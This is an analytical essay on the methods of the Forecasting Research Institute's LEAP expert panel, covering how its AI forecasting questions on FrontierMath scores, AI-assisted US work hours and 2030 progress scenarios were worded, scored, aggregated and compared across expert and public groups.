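LEAP's experts thought the rapid scenario twice as likely as the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues did. The mix of professions can't fully explain this, because although economists made up 57% of that survey's experts and 23% of LEAP's, the forecasts were also twice as high in LEAP when only economists were compared. Half of LEAP's economists gave answers between 10% and 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The ten-point gap is therefore about two-thirds of a standard deviation, much larger than any shift that weighting produced in LEAP's first three waves.

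Karger and colleagues suggest the difference could come from who took part or when they answered. LEAP's economists may follow AI more closely, since FRI found many of them through AI papers and conferences. In the other study, 43 of the 69 economists worked on growth and technology more broadly, and only 24 on AI.

The other groups give some idea of how much timing mattered. Both projects recruited superforecasters and members of the public in similar ways, and the projects' medians differed by five points for superforecasters and one point for the public. If timing affected every group equally, it would explain at most about half of the economists' gap. The rest could depend on which economists the researchers invited and which accepted.

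The true gap may be larger. Karger and colleagues showed their respondents the average expert forecasts from LEAP's first wave, including 22.3% for the rapid scenario. If seeing that number influenced people, it probably brought their answers closer to LEAP's. The two forecasts need not match, though, because LEAP's figure was the expected share of panelists who would choose the scenario, while the new question asked for the probability that it would be the most popular choice.

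The surveys agreed much more closely about economic growth. In both, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year until 2030. Assuming rapid AI progress, the forecasts were 3.3% in the study by Karger and colleagues and 3.0% in LEAP. The choice of experts seems to have mattered more for beliefs about the speed of AI progress than for beliefs about its effect on growth.

The economic study also shows that weighting can matter more than it did in LEAP's first three waves. Karger and colleagues weighted only the economists, by experience and continent, because few senior or North American economists had responded. Economists with more than 20 years of experience made up 57% of the sampling frame but 26% of participants. Under the rapid scenario, weighting lowered the economists' median forecast for the US labor force participation rate in 2050 from 58% to 55%. The rate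 was 62.6% in 2025, so weighting increased the forecast fall from 4.6 to 7.6 percentage points.

A constant bias does less harm when the aim is to track changes of opinion. If LEAP's economists always give the rapid scenario ten points more than a broader sample would, subtracting one wave from another removes the excess. But this works only if the missing experts change their minds at the same pace as those who answered. Lab staff who declined may have seen new models before release and revised their forecasts months before anyone else. Attrition makes comparing waves harder still, because the people who leave the panel may be the ones whose views are changing fastest.

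## The FrontierMath question: wording, collecting and scoring a forecast

In the first wave, in summer 2025, FRI asked the panel to forecast the highest score an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a test of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, which developed the test, keeps nearly all the problems private, so models are less likely to have been trained on them. The first date has passed, so anyone can now score the forecasts for that date.

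### Turning a topic into a question

Some of FRI's questions start from what leading figures in AI write in public. Murphy and colleagues sort all the questions into five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example from the first three waves |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What drives AI progress | Global private investment in AI |
| Capabilities | What AI systems can do | The best score on FrontierMath |
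| Adoption | How widely and intensively people use AI | The share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles |
| Impacts | Effects on society | The change in the number of white-collar jobs |
| Scenarios | Bundles of outcomes that describe a possible future | Slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 |

FRI bases some questions on earlier answers. In Wave 1, panelists described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, and FRI turned their answers into a list for panelists to make forecasts about in Wave 2. FRI plans to repeat some questions yearly and asks others only once, often in response to a new model or a policy debate.

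Panelists answer in one of three formats. For an event, they give the probability that it will happen, which FRI grades with the Brier score (the squared gap between the probability and the outcome). For a quantity, they usually give quantile forecasts, as they did for FrontierMath, but sometimes they give a single number, which FRI grades by its squared error.

A single-number forecast and a middle quantile can differ even when they come from the same belief, so comparing the two formats could suggest a difference of opinion where none exists. Suppose a panelist thinks a figure has a 90% chance of being 10 and a 10% chance of being 110. The best single number to report under squared error is the mean, 20, while the best middle forecast under quantile scoring is the median, 10.

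The superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that a poorly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The FrontierMath question was most likely to cause confusion about which problems would count and who would run the test.

At the time, the problems fell into three tiers. A quarter were in Tier 1, at the level of a top undergraduate or a mathematics olympiad. Half were in Tier 2, which requires a serious graduate-level background, and a quarter were in Tier 3, which requires an expert in the relevant specialty. Epoch AI was adding a fourth tier of problems that would take experts weeks or months, and FRI told panelists to leave it out. Without that instruction, two panelists who expected the same performance could have given different forecasts. If they expected a model to solve 40% of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 5% of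 the 50 in Tier 4, one would have answered 40% by excluding Tier 4 and the other 35% by including it.

The choice of tester makes a similar difference. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that OpenAI's own tests gave its o3 model about 25% on FrontierMath, but the highest score Epoch AI found for it was 18.7%. FRI specified that Epoch AI's results would settle the question.

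### What panelists saw

The survey page gave the best score so far as 19%, which OpenAI's o4-mini had achieved in Epoch AI's tests as of 16 April 2025. It also listed the scores of an earlier model, o3-mini, which had achieved 15.6% in Tier 1, 6.8% in Tier 2 and 5.8% in Tier 3. Weighted by tier size, those scores come to about 9% overall, so the record had recently more than doubled.

Each panelist entered nine numbers, three for each of three dates, by dragging them on a chart of past scores or typing them into boxes. The question included an explanation of quantiles. Panelists could edit their forecasts for a short period after the wave's release.

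The last date was more than five years away, so FRI also planned for trouble with the benchmark. If Epoch AI had no credible score to offer, FRI would settle the answer with advice from at least three specialists in AI evaluation from outside the panel. The criteria covered three situations in particular:

- If Epoch AI changed the benchmark in any way beyond adding Tier 4, FRI would pay Epoch AI or a contractor to test leading models on the version from April 2025, and would turn to the specialists only if this proved impossible.
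- If nobody reported scores in the year before a deadline, perhaps because models had passed 90% and the test had lost its interest, FRI would go to the specialists.
- If there was evidence that contaminated training data had substantially raised a model's score, FRI could adjust the result or disqualify it.

The rule about training data is especially relevant to this benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. An OpenAI model held the record shown on the survey page, but FRI's background text did not mention OpenAI's funding or access. This access is not evidence that OpenAI trained its models on the problems.

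### Checking the answers

FRI corrects or discards invalid forecasts before analyzing the data. It changes impossible values to the nearest possible value, so 110% becomes 100%. If a panelist's quantiles are out of order, such as a 25% value above the 50% value, it discards that person's forecast for the question. For the FrontierMath question, it also raises any forecast below 19% to 19%, because the question asks for the highest score achieved by each date, which can't be lower than a score already achieved.

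The survey software should reject impossible or inconsistent numbers, but panelists can introduce them while editing. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the three checks changed or removed less than 1% of forecasts.

Raising the low forecasts makes sense, but it can hide a misunderstanding. Someone who enters 12% may have thought the question was about a typical model rather than the best one, and after the correction that person appears to be predicting no progress. With so few cases, the effect on the medians must be tiny.

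FRI also excludes people who put in very little effort, which it defines as averaging both less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per rationale. It doesn't exclude people for speed alone, because panelists who skip questions on which they have inside information also finish quickly. Over the first three waves, the rule excluded two experts and 35 members of the public.

### Scoring three quantiles

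FRI scores each quantile separately. If the forecaster gives the value q for quantile t, and the outcome turns out to be y, the loss is:

- t × (y − q) if y is at or above q
- (1 − t) × (q − y) if y is below q

A lower loss is better. Murphy and colleagues call this loss the S-score, and statisticians also call it pinball loss. At the 25% quantile, the penalty per point is three times as large for a forecast above the outcome as for one below it. At the 75% quantile the ratio is reversed, and at the median the penalties are equal.

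Suppose a forecaster gave quantiles of 25%, 35% and 50% for January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The outcome was 15.7 points above the lowest quantile, for a loss of 0.25 × 15.7 = 3.925. It was 5.7 points above the middle quantile, for a loss of 0.5 × 5.7 = 2.85, and 9.3 points below the highest, for a loss of 0.25 × 9.3 = 2.325. The total loss is 9.1.

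| Forecast for January 2026 | 25% quantile | 50% quantile | 75% quantile | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example forecaster | 25 | 35 | 50 | 9.10 |
| Median expert answers | 23.3 | 31 | 41.3 | 9.35 |
| Median public answers | 20 | 27 | 35 | 16.30 |
| No progress | 19 | 19 | 19 | 32.55 |

The rows for experts and the public use each group's median answer for each quantile, so they don't show any one person's forecast. The experts' middle forecast was four points further from the outcome than the example forecaster's, but their upper quantile missed by less than a point, which nearly made up for it.

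Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by answering honestly, as the example forecaster's 75% quantile shows. The forecaster believes the outcome has a 50% chance of exceeding 35 and a 25% chance of exceeding 50. Raising the answer by one point reduces the penalty by 0.75 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.25 if the outcome is lower. At 35, both are equally likely, so raising the answer by one point reduces the expected penalty by 0.25. At 50, the outcome has only a 25% chance of being higher, so the expected reduction (0.25 × 0.75) equals the expected increase (0.75 × 0.25). Beyond 50, raising the answer further increases the expected penalty. The best answer is therefore 50, the forecaster's true 75% quantile.

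The same argument works for every quantile. If F(q) is the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome below q, raising q changes the expected loss at a rate of (1 − t)F(q) − t(1 − F(q)), which simplifies to F(q) − t. The expected loss is therefore lowest when F(q) = t, which is the definition of the quantile FRI asked for.

### Prizes

Losses on different questions are not directly comparable, since an error of ten is large in percentage points but trivial in billions of dollars of investment. FRI therefore rescales the scores using the average and spread for each question before awarding accuracy prizes. Panelists who join late have a chance of winning in proportion to the number of questions they answer, and answering an extra question never reduces anyone's chance. FRI awards separate prizes for rationales, so a panelist can win a prize for a good argument long before the outcome is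 known.

Forecasters have reason to report honestly if their rewards rise steadily with accuracy, but a large prize for first place can give them reason to exaggerate. Suppose 100 panelists all hold the beliefs in the example above, and the prize goes to the one whose middle forecast is closest to the outcome. If everyone reports 35, each has a 1% chance of winning a random tie-break. But if one panelist reports 55 instead, that person wins whenever the outcome is above 45. By the panelist's own beliefs, exaggerating raises the chance of winning to more than 25%, even though it worsens the expected score.

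Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing work by Lichtendahl and Winkler, but leave the details of the prize formula to a later update. Judging people on many questions would normally help, because a gambler is unlikely to be lucky on most of them, but LEAP's questions are closely related. Someone who exaggerated their forecasts for benchmarks, investment and adoption would in effect be making one big bet, and could finish first if AI advanced quickly.

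Prizes also give people more reason to think hard about near dates than distant ones. FRI has planned the panel for three years, which end more than two years before the 2031 deadline.

### The forecasts and the scores

| | By the end of 2025 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Middle half of experts | 27–38% | 41–70% | 60–90% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

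Superforecasters gave forecasts similar to the experts'. About 23% of experts expected AI to reach at least 90% by the end of 2030.

Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% in August 2025, just after the panelists had answered, and the record reached 40.7% by the end of the year. That was almost ten points above the experts' median forecast for that date, but still within the range they considered likely, since the median expert gave about a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%.

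Scores rose much more over the next six months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Taken at face value, that was 12 points above the median expert's forecast for 2030, with four and a half years still to go. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts had also underestimated progress on a programming benchmark in Wave 4.

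Scores on Tier 4 rose even faster, though they don't count towards the LEAP question. In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, according to The Decoder, and by June Fable 5 had reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model in September 2026. The main Tier 4 scores use only the 41 private problems, so 98% means missing just one. Epoch AI's *AI in math* shows that GPT-6 Astra also set a record that month on the organization's broader index of mathematical ability. The best score on Tiers 1–3 is therefore probably now above 87%.

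Fable 5 did about equally well on Tier 4 and on the supposedly easier tiers. The tiers reflect how much training and effort a human needs to solve the problems, which has proved a poor guide to how hard they are for AI. There were already signs of this in the breakdown on the survey page, where o3-mini had solved some of the problems meant for specialists but failed more than 80% of those in Tier 1. Epoch AI's reviewer made a similar mistake in 2025, reasoning that a model able to handle most graduate-level problems might score around 75% by the end of that year.

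### When the benchmark changed

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI says it corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five, leaving 295. These changes go beyond adding Tier 4, so they meet FRI's condition for returning to the April 2025 version.

They came too late to affect the answer for January 2026. But for the 2028 and 2031 deadlines, FRI's rules require it to have leading models tested on the original problems. This should be feasible because Epoch AI has kept the first version available.

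Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version, but its score on the original could be much lower. If the model solves 87% of the 172 problems that Epoch AI did not change, it gets about 150 right. If every correction changed the answer, the model would get no credit for its right answers to the faulty problems, and it would score about 50% on the original 300. If no correction changed the answer, its score would stay close to 87%. The official result for a model like Fable 5 could therefore fall on either side of the experts' 55% forecast for 2027.

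FRI's rule would keep the question the same for everyone, as intended, but it would also preserve the errors in the test. Panelists were trying to predict how many hard problems AI could solve, and a test with wrong answers measures that poorly. On the corrected problems, AI took about a year to pass the level the median expert had expected it to reach in five and a half years. FRI could award prizes under its rules and publish the result on the corrected version next to the official one.

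The errors may also have made the panel's forecasts for January 2026 look more accurate than they would have on a sound test. If wrong official answers lowered scores in 2025, the experts' forecast of 31% was even further off than it appeared. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models then available could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. They may have failed some of the other problems because the official answers were wrong.

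On the published evidence, neither of the other two fallback rules has been triggered. A score of 98% on Tier 4 does not count as saturation of Tiers 1–3, and a score above 90% on those tiers would matter only if nobody reported results for a year. Such a gap could well occur before 2031, because Epoch AI has already moved on to unsolved problems. It introduced one benchmark of them in January 2026 and another in September, with 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

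### Did the 19% help or mislead?

Showing every panelist the current record makes differences between their forecasts more likely to reflect different expectations about progress than gaps in what they know about current scores. Without it, a panelist who had missed OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 might have started from the previous best score of 2%.

Forecasters may anchor, meaning that they start from a number they have been shown and adjust too little. A survey by the website AI Digest offers a rough comparison. It also asked about the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, but once o3 appeared, it used OpenAI's figure of about 24% as the baseline. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was 40%, almost exactly right. In both surveys, the median forecast was 1.6 to 1.7 times the baseline.

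That is what we would expect if people scaled up the number they were given. But the two groups were forecasting over different lengths of time and probably had different views of AI. AI Digest's survey began around the start of the year, whereas LEAP's panelists were forecasting less than seven months ahead. AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through social media and its own newsletter, and half of them expected that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

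An outdated baseline can also mislead all the forecasters at once. AI Digest asked for forecasts of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and gave a baseline of $4.7 billion that relied on an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the true baseline at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. But most of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion.

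LEAP has had the same problem. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours, but the study behind that figure was later revised, and the midpoint of the new range was 4.1%.

Shared errors like these are harder to deal with than individual ones because averaging doesn't remove them. If 250 forecasters are each off by around 15 points in random directions, their average will typically be off by only about one point. But if a baseline also pulls every forecast down by eight points, the average will be about eight points too low however many people answer. On FrontierMath, at least three-quarters of the experts and at least three-quarters of the public gave a central forecast below the actual score for January 2026. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a burst of progress that few people had reason to expect.

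The survey page contained enough information for a better forecast. One panelist noted that scores had been rising by about five points every couple of months. At that pace, the score would rise from 19% in April to about 40% by January. Others looked at the same history and expected a slowdown. Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid gains, then a plateau. Some panelists thought FrontierMath was entering the steep part, while others thought the fastest progress was over.

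FRI could measure anchoring directly by randomly splitting the panel in half and showing each half a different but accurate score for o3, such as Epoch AI's 18.7% and OpenAI's 25%, with a note on who ran each test. If the half shown 25% gave clearly higher forecasts for the same Epoch AI result, the displayed number would be affecting the forecasts.

This would be useful to know before FRI repeats the question. If FRI shows panelists a new baseline of 87% and raises lower forecasts to match, as it did with 19%, the median for 2030 must rise by at least 12 points from its original 75%. Some panelists may also have become more optimistic about AI in general, but we couldn't tell how many from the increase alone. Their forecasts on other questions, where the baseline has hardly changed, would be better evidence.

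## The work-hours question: combining hundreds of forecasts

In the third wave, in autumn 2025, FRI asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The median expert's answers were 4%, 8% and 18%. About 260 experts took part in the wave, and each gave three quantiles for each date, so getting from their answers to the published 18% took a good deal of calculation.

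The outcome will itself be a survey estimate. FRI plans to take it from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks American workers how they use generative AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 with about 5,000 responses per round. The researchers recruit from a commercial panel that is not a random sample, so they aim for a representative mix of respondents and then rake the answers, as FRI does. If they publish a range, FRI will use its average. If they publish nothing, FRI will use a similar study or, failing that, ask LEAP's panelists to estimate the figure.

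The survey page listed the outdated baseline of 2.0% as the average of the latest study's range, 1.3–5.4%. That average is 3.35%, and FRI had taken the 2.0% from an earlier version of the study. The revised figure for November 2024 is 4.1%, the midpoint of a new range of 1.6–6.6%. The median expert's forecast for the end of 2025 was therefore slightly below the level the share had probably reached a year earlier.

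The forecast of 18% is nine times the baseline that panelists saw but 4.4 times the revised one. A panelist who expected use to grow ninefold would have given a much higher number if FRI had shown the right baseline, while one who thought AI would help with about a fifth of the country's work would have answered 18% either way. The median doesn't show which way panelists reasoned.

FRI should have better data when it scores the later dates. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog reports that the share of work hours assisted by AI is now a quarterly series and has risen steadily. But the series gives one figure per quarter, while FRI's baseline is the midpoint of a wide range. FRI will need to check that the two are comparable before it treats any difference as growth.

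### The median expert

FRI calculates the 18% by ordering the experts' central forecasts (their 50% quantiles) and finding the point with half of the total weight on each side. The weights come from raking. Suppose five experts give central forecasts of 5%, 9%, 18%, 30% and 40%. With equal weights, the median is 18%. If the experts with the two lowest forecasts each count as 1.5 people and the other three each count as two-thirds of a person, the weighted median drops to 9%.

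"The median expert" is therefore a position in a ranked list of forecasts, and different people can hold it for different questions and dates. Perhaps nobody on the panel expects both 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030.

The median can also stay the same while people change their minds. If the two lowest forecasters in the example raised their answers to 15% and 17%, two-fifths of the group would have become much more optimistic about adoption, but the median would still be 18%. FRI can detect such a shift by comparing each person's old and new answers.

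### Three ranges around 18%

Murphy and colleagues publish three ranges alongside the median, and readers can easily confuse them.

| Figure for 2030 | How FRI calculates it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Weighted median of experts' central forecasts | The middle of expert opinion |
| 9–30% | Middle half of experts' central forecasts | Disagreement between experts |
| 9–28% | From the median 25% quantile to the median 75% quantile | Roughly, how unsure individual experts are |
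| 7.3–34.6% | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Disagreement and individual uncertainty together |

The similarity of 9–30% and 9–28% is a coincidence. If every expert had given a central forecast of 18% but been very unsure of it, the range of central forecasts would have been a single point, while the median quantiles would still have been far apart. If the experts had instead been certain of different numbers with a median of 18%, both median quantiles would have been 18%, however much the experts disagreed.

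The 9–28% range is only a rough measure even of individual uncertainty, because the 9% and the 28% may come from different people. Suppose three experts give 25% and 75% quantiles of 10 and 20, 20 and 60, and 50 and 60. The median quantiles are 20 and 60, which are 40 points apart, but two of the three experts gave ranges only 10 points wide. Murphy and colleagues warn against reading the 9–28% range as an ordinary confidence interval, and they plan to report the width of each forecaster's own range.

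### From three numbers to a curve

To calculate the pooled distribution, FRI needs a complete probability distribution for each expert, but it has only three points, so it fits a standard curve to them. It uses the Beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and the Gamma distribution for quantities with a limit on only one side, such as dollars of investment. Each curve has two parameters, which FRI chooses numerically to minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve's quantiles and the expert's three answers.

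If an expert gives 8%, 18% and 33% as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3.5 fits those answers almost perfectly. Under this distribution, the probability that the share will be below x is 1 − (1 − x)^3.5, which puts the same percentiles at 7.9%, 18.0% and 32.7%.

FRI then mixes the curves. In effect, it picks an expert at random, favoring those with larger weights, draws one possible outcome from that expert's curve, and repeats this many times. For work hours in 2030, a quarter of the outcomes fell below 7.3% and a quarter above 34.6%.

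The median of this pooled distribution can differ from the median expert forecast. On the question about sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2027, the median expert forecast was 1.6%, but the pooled median was 2.5%.

Each curve is least reliable in its tails, below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile. The curve in the example puts a 5% chance on a share above 58%, though FRI never asked the expert about such an outcome. A second expert could give the same three answers but believe that manual work will keep the share below 45%, and a third could give them but think that anything up to 100% is possible. If both spread their probability evenly within the intervals set by their answers and the limits they have in mind, their standard deviations are 14 and 26 points. FRI would give both the same curve, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

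Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be less reliable in the tails. This problem can also affect the middle half of the pooled distribution, though less than the extremes. For an expert whose 75% quantile is 15%, for example, an outcome of 34.6% is far into the guessed part of the curve.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The pooled distribution can be wide because individual experts are unsure or because they disagree with one another. FRI separates the two with a rule called the law of total variance:

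total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose two equally weighted forecasters have means of 10 and 30 and standard deviations of 5 and 15. Their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Each mean is ten points from the overall mean of 20, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is 225, with 56% from individual uncertainty and 44% from disagreement. The second forecaster contributes 90% of the individual uncertainty, so the 56% does not describe a typical member of the pair.

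For work hours in 2030, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance in the pooled distribution, and disagreement among experts accounts for 47%. The pooled standard deviation is 22 points, so uncertainty alone would give a standard deviation of about 16 points and disagreement alone about 15. An official who consulted one expert, and fully accounted for that expert's uncertainty, would still miss the roughly half of the variance that comes from disagreement. The split is almost the same across all questions with quantile forecasts in the first three waves, with 49% from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

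For the end of 2025, at most a few months away, the share from individual uncertainty was higher, at 65%. The standard deviation was 5.7 points, surprisingly large given that half of the experts gave central forecasts between 3% and 5.1%. Variance depends on squared distances, so a few very high forecasts, or long tails on the fitted curves, probably account for much of the spread.

Among members of the public, individual uncertainty accounts for only 37% of the variance in forecasts across all questions. On work hours in 2030, they disagreed with one another almost as much as experts did but expressed far more confidence in their own answers. The middle half of their central forecasts covers 18 points (5–23%), compared with 21 for experts, while their median quantiles are only eight points apart (6–14%), compared with 19 for experts. Whether they were overconfident will depend on how often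 the outcomes fall outside their ranges.

If the pooled distribution narrows when FRI repeats a question, the same variance split can show whether the experts have moved closer together or have each become more certain.

### Other ways to combine forecasts

The mean is a simple alternative to the median. In the earlier example of five experts, the mean is 20.4%. If the highest forecaster changes 40% to 90%, the mean rises to 30.4% and the median stays at 18%. The median therefore protects well against typing errors and wild guesses, but a well-informed minority can also expect an enormous change without affecting the headline figure. The mean has the advantage of moving when anyone changes their answer. FRI uses the mean for questions about scenarios because the mean probabilities add up to 100% and the medians may not.

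Neither method accounts for what forecasters might learn by sharing their evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two people each receive an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. A person whose clue points to the event gives it an 80% chance. Each person is calibrated, meaning that events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. When both clues point to the event, the average forecast is still 80%, but the true probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. A mixture of calibrated forecasts can therefore be badly calibrated.

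Murphy and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting's work on this problem and say that pooling the distributions may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts. The pooled distribution is better read as a description of what experts believe. If the experts have different evidence, it will tend to be wider than their combined knowledge justifies.

One remedy is extremizing, or pushing an average probability away from 50%, for example from 80% to 94%. Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others have argued for it. The right amount depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both people in the example had seen the same clue, 80% would be correct and extremizing would make the forecast worse. LEAP's panelists all read the same background page and follow much of the same news, so a large adjustment would be hard to justify.

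FRI could also give more weight to people who have been accurate before. It had records for 832 members of the public who had earlier answered 24 short-term questions, on topics such as the temperature in May and Meta's share price. Murphy and colleagues split them into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, then compared the two halves' answers on 68 LEAP forecasts. The halves did not differ significantly on 50% of the forecasts. The more accurate half expected less AI progress on 28% and more on 22%. Weighting the public by these records would therefore have had no consistent effect on the results. Accuracy on AI questions might be a better guide, but more of those questions must resolve before FRI can estimate anyone's skill with much confidence.

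For now the median is a reasonable choice. Murphy and colleagues note that more elaborate methods exist, but they cite research in which a simple median performs well in many settings. The median is also easy to understand, and it doesn't require FRI to decide in advance which experts to trust most.

### Comparing groups

FRI uses the Mann–Whitney test to check gaps such as the one between the experts' 18% and the public's 10%. The test uses only the order of the forecasts, so the highest forecast counts the same whether it is 90% or 50%.

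FRI measures the size of the difference with Cliff's delta. Every member of one group is paired with every member of the other, and delta is the share of pairs in which the first person's forecast is higher minus the share in which it is lower. Suppose three experts forecast 9%, 18% and 30%, and three members of the public forecast 5%, 10% and 23%. The expert's forecast is higher in six of the nine pairs and lower in three, so Cliff's delta is 3/9, or 0.33. In the real data it was 0.29, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would give a higher forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 65% of the time.

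Both measures are necessary because statistical significance depends heavily on group size. Murphy and colleagues compared groups on 68 forecasts from 14 questions for which they could say which direction meant faster AI progress. Experts differed significantly from the public on about 91% of these forecasts and from superforecasters on about 31%. These percentages exaggerate how much closer superforecasters are to experts than the public is. There are about 1,400 members of the public and only 60 superforecasters, so a small difference is far more likely to reach significance with the public. Cliff's delta across the 68 forecasts differed much less, at 0.16 for experts against the public and 0.10 for experts against superforecasters. On driverless ride-hailing trips in 2030, experts were further from the superforecasters (0.37) than from the public (0.26).

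The same caution applies to the 32 significant differences between the four groups of experts. FRI compared all six pairs of groups on each of the 68 forecasts, making 408 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences.

If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more significant results only about once in 100 times, but they overlap a great deal. The drug question alone supplies nine forecasts. If economists had unusual views about drugs, they could differ from the other three groups on all nine, and that one disagreement would produce 27 significant results. The 32 results are therefore weak evidence that the professions disagree.

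They are also weak evidence that the professions agree. With 70 people in each of two groups, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true Cliff's delta is at least about 0.27, which is nearly as large as the gap between experts and the public on work hours. The test would miss a gap half that size about 70% of the time. Murphy and colleagues mention that the smaller groups limit these comparisons, but their statement that there are "no discernible differences" could still give readers too strong an impression of agreement. FRI could publish a confidence interval for each delta. For groups of 70, even an estimate of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.19, so the professions could still differ.

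### Reading the rationales

To understand why one expert answers 9% and another 30%, FRI compares the rationales behind high and low forecasts and summarizes how the arguments differ.

People with high forecasts often argued that AI would arrive inside software that offices already use, such as Microsoft's and Google's, and that competition would force companies to adopt it. Several expected use to rise as people who had relied on AI as students entered the workforce. People with low forecasts replied that organizations change slowly and that plumbers and bartenders have little use for a language model. The two sides also disagreed about whether existing AI was good enough or would have to improve first.

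Later evidence can test some of these arguments. One panelist with a high forecast cited an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of US workers. The panelist compared this potential with current use, "2% of work hours", and inferred that growth would be explosive. Bick and colleagues have since compared several predictions of this type with what workers report. The predictions explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, so estimates of potential differ widely in how well they match actual use. As the skeptics expected, adoption was lowest in personal services and manual tasks. But in four out of five detailed occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, which suggests that it had spread well beyond programmers and analysts. These figures are shares of workers rather than hours, so they don't settle the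 forecast.

The rationales also reveal a problem with the question. Some panelists gave low forecasts because they expected AI to replace workers or to finish its part of a job very quickly. One asked whether a five-hour brief that AI cuts to 30 minutes would count as half an hour of assisted work or five hours. A job that disappears would contribute no hours. In the group comparisons, however, Murphy and colleagues treat a higher forecast on this question as a prediction of faster AI progress. They left out a question on employment by occupation because it was unclear whether a higher forecast meant faster progress, and the rationales suggest that forecasts of work hours should be read with similar caution.

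FRI writes in its summaries that "many" or "several" panelists made an argument, but doesn't give counts. Readers can't tell whether an argument was common among people with high forecasts or just expressed well by a few of them. FRI could ask people who hadn't seen the forecasts to sort the rationales by argument, then publish how often each argument appeared at different forecast levels.

Such a record would become more valuable when FRI asks the question again. If an expert's forecast rises from 10% to 20%, the cause could be new evidence about adoption, the corrected baseline or a different reading of "assisted". FRI may be able to tell which by comparing the expert's two rationales.

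## The AI progress scenarios: questions settled by the panel's own votes

FRI can use a survey of workers to settle the question about the share of work hours. No organization publishes a figure for how capable AI is overall, though that is what many people most want experts to predict. In Wave 1, FRI described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, and the panel will decide then which is closest to the truth.

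### Three versions of 2030

Murphy and colleagues print the full descriptions, which run to several paragraphs each. The main differences are these:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI handles about half of freelance jobs that take an expert eight hours | AI handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | AI reviews the literature like a capable PhD student, but breakthroughs come from humans | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | AI compresses years of research into days, weeks or months |
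| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit as usual | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do both in any US home as fast as most people | Clean up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Cars | Still not fully self-driving | Drive anywhere a person can | 99.9% safer than human drivers, and able to go off-road |

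The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability generally counts if some system performs about as reliably as a professional did in 2025 and its computing costs are no higher than that professional's pay.

FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". It plans to hold that vote in December 2030. Experts' answers averaged 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Superforecasters averaged 14% for rapid, and the public averaged 26%.

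FRI wants to reward accurate forecasts, but it can't reward anyone for predicting rapid progress if people still disagree in 2030 about whether it happened. It will, however, be able to count how many panelists vote for "rapid". FRI could also have left the question unscored, as it did with a Wave 1 question about AI's impact on society, which it called "inherently subjective".

### A share of votes or a probability?

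FRI asked panelists what percentage of the panel would vote for each scenario. In the launch paper, Murphy and colleagues reported the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. A panelist who is certain that 30% of the panel will vote for rapid, 60% for moderate and 10% for slow gives rapid no chance of winning the vote, yet the paper would have recorded a 30% chance of rapid progress.

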